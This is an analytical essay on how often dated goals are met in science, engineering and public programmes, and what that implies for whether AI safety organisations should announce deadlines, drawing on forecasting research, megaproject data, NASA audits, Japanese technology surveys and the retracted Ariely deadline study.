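A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every prediction a 50% chance would score 0.25 on average. At 67% the score would be 0.22, and at 90% it would be 0.09. The foundation's score is about the same as the 67% forecaster's. Its staff had a realistic idea of how uncertain they were, but they could not often tell in advance which grants would succeed.

The foundation warned that staff usually scored their own predictions, and that the scored predictions were not a random sample of all those made. Someone who has lost interest in a grant, for example, may never score their predictions about it. Even so, several hundred scored predictions provide much more evidence about calibration than the six statements of "high" or "moderate" confidence on Anthropic's closed goals, which are among the nearest recent equivalents in AI safety. The forecasts that ARIA collected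 from applicants would add to this evidence if the agency published them.

### Who publishes a review

A reader of *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) commented that annual reflections by someone working full-time on alignment had been "sorely lacking". If such reflections are rare, the researchers who publish them are probably not typical. Wentworth and Byrnes both write a great deal in public, have worked on one problem for years, and expect readers to argue with them. Researchers who give up partway through a year and take another job have little reason to write a review at the end of it.

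Byrnes wrote yearly reviews for 2022, 2024 and 2025 but not for 2023, so anyone who wants to check his 2023 plan against results has to piece them together from his other writing.

Organisations have a different reason to be selective, because their newsletters help them keep donors. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) opens its review of the year by thanking supporters, then introduces "highlights" of the Center's research, the first of which it calls a breakthrough. This is normal for such a newsletter, but readers can't work out a success rate from highlights because they leave out the projects that failed.

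The missing reviews could change the success rate a lot. Suppose that 40 researchers post a plan in January, that 15 of them post a review in December, and that 9 of those 15 achieved their main goal. The success rate among the reviewers is 60%. However detailed their reviews are, the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 23% (9 out of 40), if none of the other 25 succeeded, to 85% (34 out of 40), if they all did.

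The published reviews could make the success rate look either higher or lower than it is. People with good news may be keener to write, but Wentworth, Byrnes and MIRI all published disappointing results, perhaps because people who write such reviews are more willing than most to admit failure. To measure the actual rate, someone would have to save every plan that researchers post in a given January, contact each researcher a year later, and record those who don't reply as a separate group.

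## How often dated goals are met in science and engineering

Too few dated goals in AI safety have reached an outcome to show how often such goals are met, and researchers choose which reviews to publish, so the published ones are not a fair sample. Other fields have much longer records, which a forecaster can use by picking a reference class (a set of past projects similar enough to the new one) and finding its base rate (the share that ended in a given way). If 30 of 100 comparable projects finished on time, a sensible first estimate of the next project's chance of doing so is 30%.

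British officials adopted this method, called reference-class forecasting, for large transport projects in 2004, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). Planners collect finished projects of the same type, work out how far each went over budget, and add a margin to the new budget based on how much risk they accept. For roads, 80% of past projects overran by 32% or less, so a planner who accepts a 20% risk of overspending adds 32%. For rail, even a planner who accepts a 50% risk has to add 40%. The same method works for estimating completion dates.

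*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* notes that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called using the results of similar past projects "the single most important piece of advice" for improving forecasts. But the forecast depends on which projects are counted as similar, and a new kind of research has no obvious reference class.

### Individual tasks

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses and asked when they would submit them. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

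| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, about 64% longer than their best estimates. This average leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. Still, students who predicted longer times generally took longer.

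The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler and colleagues attribute it to people imagining the steps of the task ahead (the inside view) and neglecting how long similar tasks took (the outside view). When people do remember a late project, they blame something unlikely to happen again, such as a visit from relatives.

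In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the new prediction. Observers who predicted when somebody else would finish made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long the work would take. A team that wants a realistic date can therefore check its own record and ask an outsider, though the outsider may overestimate the time needed.

According to *Backward planning*, later researchers have found the same optimism in many personal, academic and work tasks. But in a classroom survey, students said they finished about two-thirds of their projects later than they expected and about three-quarters on the day they were due. The 30% figure may therefore be too low for a goal with a deadline that somebody else enforces.

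### Large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected results from more than 16,000 of them. They cover over 20 fields and 136 countries and go back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. His co-author Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that just under half came in on budget, and about 8.5% came in on budget and on time. Only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. PMI (2026), the project managers' association, repeats that last figure.

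Out of 1,000 projects, about 85 met their budget and date, and 5 of those 85 also did what they were supposed to do. These figures do not include the share that finished on time regardless of cost, which could be well above 8.5%.

Flyvbjerg had earlier made a rough estimate, in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), that one project in a thousand succeeds on all three measures. He multiplied three one-in-ten chances, which aren't independent because late projects usually cost more. The rate in the larger database is five times as high, but still only one in 200. Flyvbjerg also reported that dams took 45% longer than planned on average.

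*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared the results of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries with the estimates made when officials decided to build. On average, rail projects cost 40% more than expected and carried 34% fewer passengers. Roads cost 24% more, but their benefits were close to the forecast. The errors did not shrink over the 86 years of data.

Flyvbjerg and Bester think the projects in their sample probably did better than projects in general, since badly managed ones often release no data. Only 327 of the 2,062 projects had figures for both costs and benefits.

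Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, question the methods of Flyvbjerg's 2002 paper, which blamed low cost estimates on optimism and deliberate deception. In reply, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, insist on consistent baselines and on keeping extreme cases in the data. Estimates usually rise as planning proceeds, so a later baseline makes the overrun look smaller.

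If officials gave low estimates to win approval, the base rate is too pessimistic for someone honestly trying to predict a date. But companies also have reasons to announce attractive dates, such as recruiting researchers, so they should not assume that their own estimates are more honest.

Meeting a budget and a date can also be a poor measure of success. PMI describes a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. The system went live on time and won awards, but fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it did not suit the business. The Sydney Opera House, now one of the world's most famous buildings, failed badly by the same measures. Its planners expected to finish in 1963 for $7 million, and a smaller version opened in 1973 for $102 million.

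### NASA projects audited by Congress's watchdog

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reviews NASA's large projects every year. Its July 2026 report, *NASA* (2026), found that only two of the 18 projects in development were delayed during the past year, by one month each.

This record looks excellent partly because it is a yearly rate. If every project had a 2 in 18 chance of slipping each year, about half would slip at least once in six years. The same 18 projects had already accumulated 14 years of delay.

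Four of them finished development during the review. IMAP, a probe that studies the edge of the solar system, launched three months early. The other three missed their original dates:

- The Orion crew capsule was three years late.
- A quiet supersonic aircraft flew more than three and a half years late.
- NISAR, a radar satellite built with India, launched more than two and a half years late.

One of the four projects succeeded, but with so few projects the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 81%. GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 projects since 2009 and finds that most of those that completed development avoided significant cost overruns. That finding is about cost, and a project can stay within its budget and still be late.

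NASA gave the aircraft and the satellite new target dates, and GAO handles this well by reporting each delay against both the old and new dates. The aircraft was only one year late when measured against its new date.

The portfolio total is less reliable because it changes when projects leave. Next year, the departure of Orion, the aircraft and the satellite will remove nine and a half of the 14 years of delay, even if no other project speeds up. Cancelled projects can also leave the portfolio before they become late. In March 2026 NASA paused its planned lunar space station, which had reported no significant delay against its baseline but had several problems that threatened its launch date.

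NASA also sets its official dates only after a team has completed the technology development and a preliminary design, whereas a research group that announces a four-year goal on its first day sets its date before doing any comparable work.

### Japan's long-range technology surveys

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. In these Delphi surveys, the experts estimate when in the next 30 years a development, such as an HIV vaccine, will become a reality. They then see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again.

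Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels judged about 70% of the topics in the first five foresight surveys to have come true at least in part by the time of the assessment. The panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, so the figure does not show how many came true on time.

*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), gives realization rates about 20 years after each survey.

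| Survey | Judged in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The decline from 28% to 10% may reflect a change in topics rather than worse forecasting by experts. Later surveys had fewer short-term topics and more about basic understanding or widespread use, which are harder to achieve or judge. In a further assessment of 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) again found that about 70% had come true at least partly.

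Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure. Successive surveys predicted a way to stop cancer from spreading, each time with a later date. The fifth survey also predicted that by 2009 developers would be able to write large programs quickly and without errors, which did not happen. Other predictions failed because a better alternative emerged. Experts had expected a worldwide digital telephone network, but the internet made it unnecessary.

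The experts were also sometimes too pessimistic. In the sixth survey, they predicted that scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. In February 1997, just after they had answered, researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from such a cell.

### Putting the figures together

| Group | Sample | What counts as met | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks (Buehler and colleagues) | 37 theses | Submitted by the student's best estimate | 30% |
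| Large projects (Mind Tools) | More than 16,000 | On budget and on time | 8.5% |
| Large projects (PMI) | The same database | On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |
| NASA (GAO) | 4 projects that finished development | Ready by the original date | 25% |
| Technology forecasts (未来工学研究所) | The fifth survey's 1,149 topics | Fully realised about 20 years later | 10% |
| Technology forecasts (未来工学研究所) | The same topics | At least partly realised about 20 years later | 68% |

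The definition of success affects the success rate at least as much as the field does. When the test for large projects also includes benefits, their success rate falls to one-seventeenth of what it was. Counting partial results as successes makes the rate in the fifth survey almost seven times as high.

### Five national goals

Governments and public agencies have also set dated goals that became famous.

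| Goal | Set | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land a person on the Moon and return them safely | 1961 | End of 1969 | Apollo 11 returned on 24 July 1969 | Met |
| Sequence the human genome | 1990 | 2005 | Declared complete in April 2003, with about 8% still missing | Met early by the project's own standard |
| Cut the cost of power from large US solar plants to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2011 | 2020 | The Department of Energy announced success in September 2017 | Met early |
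| Eliminate suffering and death due to cancer (US National Cancer Institute) | 2003 | 2015 | Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015 | Missed |
| Eradicate polio worldwide | 1988 | 2000 | Cases fell by about 99%, but the virus survived | Missed |

Two of the successes need a qualification. Researchers did not publish a truly complete human genome until 2022, so on a strict reading of "complete", the original goal was met 17 years late. The solar programme had not yet met its separate targets for homes and businesses in 2017.

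In all three successful cases, people already knew roughly how to reach the goal. Rockets had put people into space, laboratories could read DNA slowly and expensively, and solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades. Nobody in 2003 knew how to prevent every death from cancer. The three successful goals also had a clear end, either an event or a measurable number.

NASA and the genome project had steady enough funding to finish their work. NASA received more than 4% of federal spending at its peak in the mid-1960s, and the genome project had about $3 billion over 13 years. For the solar target, by contrast, much of the saving came from cheap panels made in Chinese factories that the American programme did not control.

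Effective vaccines, a clear definition of success and a huge campaign funded by governments and donors have not been enough to eradicate polio. Vaccinators had to reach children almost everywhere, including in war zones and in places where parents distrusted them. The last 1% of cases was disproportionately hard to eliminate, and polio was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. A safety goal that requires every developer to cooperate could run into the same problem.

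These five goals are on the list because they are well known, so the three successes among them don't show how often dated goals are met in general. Politicians still use the Moon landing to promote new programmes. Fewer people remember that in November 1973 President Nixon announced a goal "in the spirit of Apollo", that the United States would be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. In 1980 the country still imported more than a third of its oil.

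### A worked example

Suppose a team sets a research goal with a four-year deadline. It has no method for solving the problem and loses much of its funding soon after it starts. This resembles OpenAI's superalignment goal, but the adjustments below are invented and the results are not an estimate of that goal's chances.

Odds are convenient for this calculation. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 30% is odds of 0.43. Assume that a missing method divides the odds of success by three and that lost funding halves them:

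$$\text{final odds} = \text{base odds} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}$$

A forecaster could start with the theses, 30% of which were finished on time, or with Japan's fifth survey, in which case they must decide whether to count partial results.

| Step | Theses | Fifth survey, fully realised | Fifth survey, partial results count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 10% | 68% |
| After adjusting for the missing method | 12.5% | 3.6% | 41% |
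| After adjusting for lost funding as well | 6.7% | 1.8% | 26% |

The strict survey figure is 1.8%. The theses give an estimate nearly four times as high, and counting partial results raises the survey figure to 26%. Dividing the odds for each starting figure by six leaves the ratios between those odds unchanged, so the adjustments can't remove these differences. Forecasters who argue only about the size of an adjustment may be ignoring a much larger disagreement about which starting figure to use.

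Part of the gap comes from double counting. The students knew how to write a thesis, so the first adjustment makes sense for the estimate based on theses. But many of the survey's topics had no known method in 1991, and the 10% figure already reflects this. If the second forecaster adjusts only for lost funding, the estimate is 5.3%, close to the 6.7% from the theses. This agreement depends on invented numbers, but forecasters should still adjust only for ways in which the new goal differs from the reference class.

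The survey figure describes what happened within about 20 years, mostly for topics that experts thought would take at least a decade. It makes sense for a four-year goal only if informed people expect that goal to take about four years. If they expect it to take 15 years, even 1.8% could be too high.

### Which record fits AI safety goals

A small deliverable, such as an internal report or a policy proposal, is most like the theses, because one person or a small team does familiar work. A large deliverable, such as a system that monitors all of a company's internal AI development, is more like NASA's projects or the big computer systems in Flyvbjerg's database, because many departments need to cooperate and a delay in one part can hold up the rest.

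Japan's surveys are a better guide to outcome goals, because many of the topics required a discovery and the panels checked whether the development had happened. The American programmes on explainable AI and hidden backdoors did better on deliverables than on outcomes, which also suggests that the two types of goal need separate base rates. But the survey topics were forecasts, and for most of them no single organisation had promised to meet the date. A well-funded team with a clear goal might do better than 10%, especially on a short-term topic, since topics that experts expected sooner came true more often.

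AI-assisted research could make both comparisons less useful. All these base rates come from work that people did mostly without AI, but AI agents have already tested, in two days, more than a hundred ways of correcting a model's faults. If AI made every part of a research project four times as fast, five years would bring as much progress as 20 did before, and the survey's 20-year rate might apply to a five-year goal.

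AI is unlikely to speed up every part of a project equally. NISAR's last delay came from a launch failure on another Indian mission and the investigation that followed, and faster research would not have prevented that. In AI safety, experiments may still have to wait for computing power, trials with human users, or approval from managers. An outcome goal can also become harder as AI improves, because a safeguard that works on this year's models may fail on more capable ones.

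Faster work also doesn't guarantee that more goals are met on time, because owners set dates based on how fast they expect to work. If AI had halved the time the students needed, and they had halved their predictions too, the same 30% would have finished on time. The success rate rises only if AI helps more than the owner expected when setting the date, and it falls if AI helps less.

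## Should safety organisations announce deadlines

Organisations often miss ambitious deadlines. Announcing a date can still be worthwhile if it gets more safety work done or gives outsiders information they need.

### The case for a public date

A public date can help departments with different priorities work on the same thing. Anthropic wrote in its roadmap, "By clearly and publicly articulating these goals, we are aiming for a 'forcing function'". The roadmap's only evidence for this is that Anthropic's earlier policy worked this way for the ASL-3 protections.

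*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the work those protections involved. Engineers had to build classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, and update them as better ones came along. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and made sure partners selling access to Anthropic's models followed the same rules. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

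He was well placed to see this, but he also helped invent such policies and has no comparison with a company that lacked one. The ASL-3 protections were also tied to a level of ability rather than a date, so the example supports public goals in general more than dates in particular.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy's threat of a pause mattered less than the whole company knowing its leaders had publicly backed the goal. If he is right, a dated goal could work almost as well, because staff would still want to avoid embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews. He admits he can't be confident of this. Anthropic decided in May 2026 that its data-retention project didn't need another public date.

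Dates may also attract staff by showing that a company takes a problem seriously. Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of OpenAI's plan but called the announcement "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". He praised the promised computing power and people more than the four-year deadline, and the team reportedly never received most of that computing power.

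The other two benefits are for outsiders, who can check whether a company did what it said and notice early if it is falling behind. The Midas Project could see that xAI's updated framework was late as soon as the three months had passed. Nobody could tell early whether OpenAI was behind on its goal, because the steps towards it had no dates. Outsiders can spot a lack of progress towards a distant deadline early only if the organisation also sets dates along the way.

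### The case against

A date can make a problem look solvable on schedule. OpenAI admitted that it might fail to meet its four-year goal, but people who repeat a goal often leave out such caveats. For example, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira began an opinion piece for The Information in July 2023 by quoting OpenAI's goal without the caveat.

Shapira's argument for a pause, in "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead", is also a serious objection to the date. A company that says it will solve alignment in four years and keeps building more capable models implies that the solution will arrive before the dangerous models do. But OpenAI had set its goal without promising to hold a model back if the alignment work ran late. A harsher critic called the effort window-dressing and wanted OpenAI to stop research on more capable AI until experts, regulators and the public had confidence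 in its alignment methods.

OpenAI had said it was optimistic because some ideas had done well in early experiments, researchers had increasingly useful ways to measure progress, and they could study many of the problems on existing models. These are reasons to start the research, but they don't answer Shapira's argument, since a company that had paused could still run experiments on existing models. A better reply is that OpenAI's plan depended on building an automated researcher, which would need more capable AI. Karnofsky, defending Anthropic's decision to drop its own pledge, adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat one company's pause as an opportunity. That is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it doesn't make the four-year date more reliable.

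Dates also favour work that is easy to describe and count. According to Karnofsky, the old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few security measures, particularly limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make it harder to steal a model's very large files. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

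Finally, a deadline gives an organisation an incentive to declare that it has succeeded. Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop skilled employees with authorised access to the models. Karnofsky thinks the company could probably have met the easier standard, which excluded these employees, without the network limits. He felt pressure over risk assessment because of the same incentive, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

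These last two problems can affect any goal, but a date makes them worse because the goal's owner has to announce a result that day. Goals that are too hard have the opposite problem. When Anthropic turned to ASL-4, Karnofsky saw the earlier urgency disappear because nobody had a realistic way to meet the requirements in time.

### The deadline experiment that collapsed

*Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) was the best-known evidence that deadlines work. The journal retracted it on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), so its results can no longer be used as evidence.

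In the experiment that others later repeated, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three documents, each with 100 errors. They earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost $1 for every day they were late. One group had a deadline each week, another chose its own deadlines, and the third had only the final date. The paper reported that people with weekly deadlines did best, supposedly correcting 136.1 errors on average, compared with 71.1 for people with only the final date.

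*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the experiment with 124 people and double the pay and penalties. The type of deadline made no detectable difference to the number of errors found, the days late or the money earned. Even the group with weekly deadlines submitted only 52% of its documents. An earlier run with 120 people gave nearly the same results.

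The replication was easily large enough to detect an effect as big as the original one. But with about 41 people in each group, comparing two groups would miss a real difference of 0.4 standard deviations more than half the time. The replication is therefore strong evidence against the 2002 result, but much weaker evidence that deadlines have no effect at all.

In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) examined the original data and concluded that somebody had tampered with them or made them up. In the group with only a final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" who had found the same number of errors in each of the three documents, and the twins' identification numbers were always ten apart. People usually round their estimates of how long a task took. In the replication, 85% of these estimates were round numbers, compared with only 11.7% in the original data.

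Their second post, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, reached a similar conclusion about the paper's other main experiment, which took place on an executive course at MIT. In *An Update* (Ariely, 2026), Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that his records were not good enough to explain them. Retraction Watch reports that Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, asked the journal for the retraction on 23 July.

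The original paper's finding that people choose to set themselves deadlines did hold up. When Hyndman and Bisin gave people the choice, 93% set themselves a binding early deadline for each of the first two documents. But Wertenbroch points out that people can want deadlines without benefiting from them. A company's enthusiasm for setting dates is therefore poor evidence that deadlines work.

In two other experiments that Hyndman and Bisin describe, deadlines did harm. Participants in one could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% of those who could spread the hours as they liked succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who had to meet weekly targets. In the other, people with strict deadlines put the work off until shortly before each one, then ran out of time because they had misjudged how hard the task was.

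Hyndman and Bisin conclude that intermediate deadlines make people finish earlier but do not help them do better overall. Finishing earlier may still matter in AI safety, where the same safeguard is more useful if it is ready two months sooner.

### Difficult goals and public intentions

Research on goal-setting is more encouraging. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the best-known theory, found that people usually achieve more with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best, provided they accept the goal, have the ability to reach it and get feedback on their progress. The benefit tends to be smaller on complex tasks, and someone who doesn't yet know how to do a task may do better with a goal of learning how.

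Karnofsky's preference for ambitious but achievable goals fits these findings. Some of the objections to dates do too, since Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues warned in 2009 that specific goals can narrow people's attention and encourage cheating. But a specific, difficult goal need not have a date or be public, so this research doesn't settle whether safety organisations should announce deadlines.

Even a strong intention often leads to little action. Sheeran and Webb (2016) report in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that, in a review of experiments, a medium-to-large change in people's intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in their behaviour, about 0.36 standard deviations. Nickerson and Rogers, who studied voting, note that early research found people were more likely to vote if they predicted that they would, but the result failed to replicate in a sample almost ten times as large.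 They describe deciding when, where and how to act as more effective. For a company, a plan that names the next steps and who will take them may therefore help more than a bold announcement.

In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) found in three small experiments on German students that making an intention public hindered people from carrying it out. Many people assume it helps, because someone who has announced a goal wants to appear consistent and may have to explain a failure.

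| Students | Intention | If the experimenter noticed it | If nobody noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 in psychology | Two study plans for the coming week | Acted on each on 1.92 days | Acted on each on 2.70 days |
| 30 in law | Make the most of chances to learn | Worked on cases for 41.5 minutes | Worked for 45.7 minutes |
| 29 hoping to be clinical psychologists | Watch videos of therapy | Watched for 29.5 minutes | Watched for 34.2 minutes |

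Gollwitzer and colleagues think recognition gives people part of the reward in advance. A law student who has told others about plans to read law journals may already feel a little more like a lawyer, and so feel less need to read them. A fourth experiment, with 24 law students, supported this explanation.

The effect may be much smaller than these results suggest. The first experiment relied on the students' own reports, and one of the most striking results came from only 13 strongly committed students in the third experiment. Those whose intention the experimenter had noticed watched for 28 minutes on average, compared with 39 for the others. The difference is almost three standard deviations, and such a large effect in so few people is probably an overestimate. Glessmer (2025) read some of the later literature for *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?* and had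 not reached an answer. No large, direct replication seems to exist.

### Why students are only a partial guide

Participants in these experiments worked alone on tasks they already knew how to do, for between an hour and a few weeks. Nobody tested whether a public date helps departments cooperate, which is the main benefit Anthropic claims. Proofreaders in the replication also had little to lose by giving up, because even a perfect document earned only $20, whereas a research team has salaries and reputations at stake and may not know whether a solution exists.

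A company's audience also differs from the students'. In Gollwitzer's first experiment, the researchers asked all the students a week later what they had done, and in the next two they timed them, so the follow-up was the same whether or not anyone had noticed a student's intention. Journalists and watchdog groups can usually follow up only a company's public goals, which should make it more accountable for those. But a company can also enjoy praise on the day it announces a goal, years before anyone can judge the result, and that resembles what happened to the students.

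The tendency to misjudge how hard a task will be probably carries over from the experiments to research, where it may be worse. Otherwise, the experiments are weak evidence of how a public date affects a laboratory. Karnofsky's account is more relevant but has no comparison group. A company with 20 similar internal goals could publish the dates of ten chosen at random and compare their delays with those of the other ten. Even a study that small would be better evidence than an insider's impression.

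### Five ways to disclose a date

Suppose a developer has a list of 40 dangerous abilities. In January 2027 it has good tests for 22 of them, and it wants tests for at least 36 (90%) by the end of the year. Privately, it estimates a 10% chance of reaching 36 by the end of June 2027, 60% by 31 December, and 90% by the end of June 2028.

| Option | What the developer announces in January 2027 | What this reveals | Main risk |
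|---|---|---|---|
| Public date | 36 tests by 31 December 2027 | The target | Readers take a 60% chance for a near-certainty |
| Date with a probability | The same, with a 60% chance | The developer's doubts | Staff feel free to miss the date |
| Range | An 80% chance of finishing between July 2027 and June 2028 | The likely earliest and latest dates | The last date becomes the real target |
| Private date | Only that it will publish a sealed goal in January 2028 | Nothing until the date has passed | The developer hides a goal it missed |
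| Date with an outside grader | The target and who will judge it | Whether the tests are good enough | The grader depends on the developer |

Suppose the developer has 33 tests on 31 December and reaches 36 on 31 March 2028. Against a public deadline, it is three tests short and finishes 91 days late. Anyone relying on the tests for a January decision would have had no warning of the delay.

Stating a 60% probability would have given them that warning, although the goal would still count as missed. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.36, but a single result can't show whether 60% was a good estimate. A developer can also choose a low figure to protect itself, so someone not responsible for the work should make the forecast.

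The same work counts as a success under the range, because March 2028 falls inside it. The range is still useful for planning, because someone who can accept a 10% risk of delay knows to plan for the end of June. But a range needs a probability, or the developer can make it wide enough to include almost any result.

The private date avoids telling attackers which 18 abilities the developer can't yet test for, but it needs safeguards against cheating. A developer could seal three goals with different dates and later open only the one it had met, so it should publish a numbered list of all its sealed goals and when it will open each one. To show that it hasn't altered a goal, it could leave the text with somebody else or publish a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the text that would no longer match if the text changed. The sealed text should include a long random string, because otherwise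 an outsider could work out the date by computing the code for every plausible date until one matched.

An outside grader might decide that four of the 33 tests are too easy, which would leave the developer seven short of its target of 36 instead of three. The grader could also check which abilities have no test. The target lets the developer leave out any four, and it may well leave out the four that are hardest to test for, even if they are the most dangerous. The other options don't show which abilities were left out, but a developer can combine an outside grader with any of them.

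### When each option is better

If nobody knows how to test for some of the abilities, a well-worded announcement won't help. Before deciding how to disclose the goal, the developer should estimate its chances of building the tests, based on a trial with a few of the hardest abilities and its record on similar work.

A plain public date is best for work that needs several departments, that the owner mostly controls, and that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing the list of abilities. If the work will take more than a few months, the owner should also give dates for the steps.

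A probability is more useful when the result depends on research and other people will plan around it. It is most informative when the owner has many goals, because readers can then check whether the goals given a 60% chance succeeded about 60% of the time. A range is better when people mainly need to know how late the work might be. For example, a government deciding when to make the tests compulsory would care more about the end of the range, June 2028, than about the developer's best guess.

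Keeping a deadline private makes sense if the details would help attackers, or if the organisation wants a record of its forecasts that publicity has not influenced. It is a bad choice when outsiders need to act before the deadline, because they can't respond to a delay they don't know about.

Outside grading is worthwhile when success is hard to judge and the goal's owner gains from claiming it. That would be the case if the developer wanted to use its 36 tests to justify releasing a more capable model. The developer should then also promise not to release the model until the grader accepts the tests.
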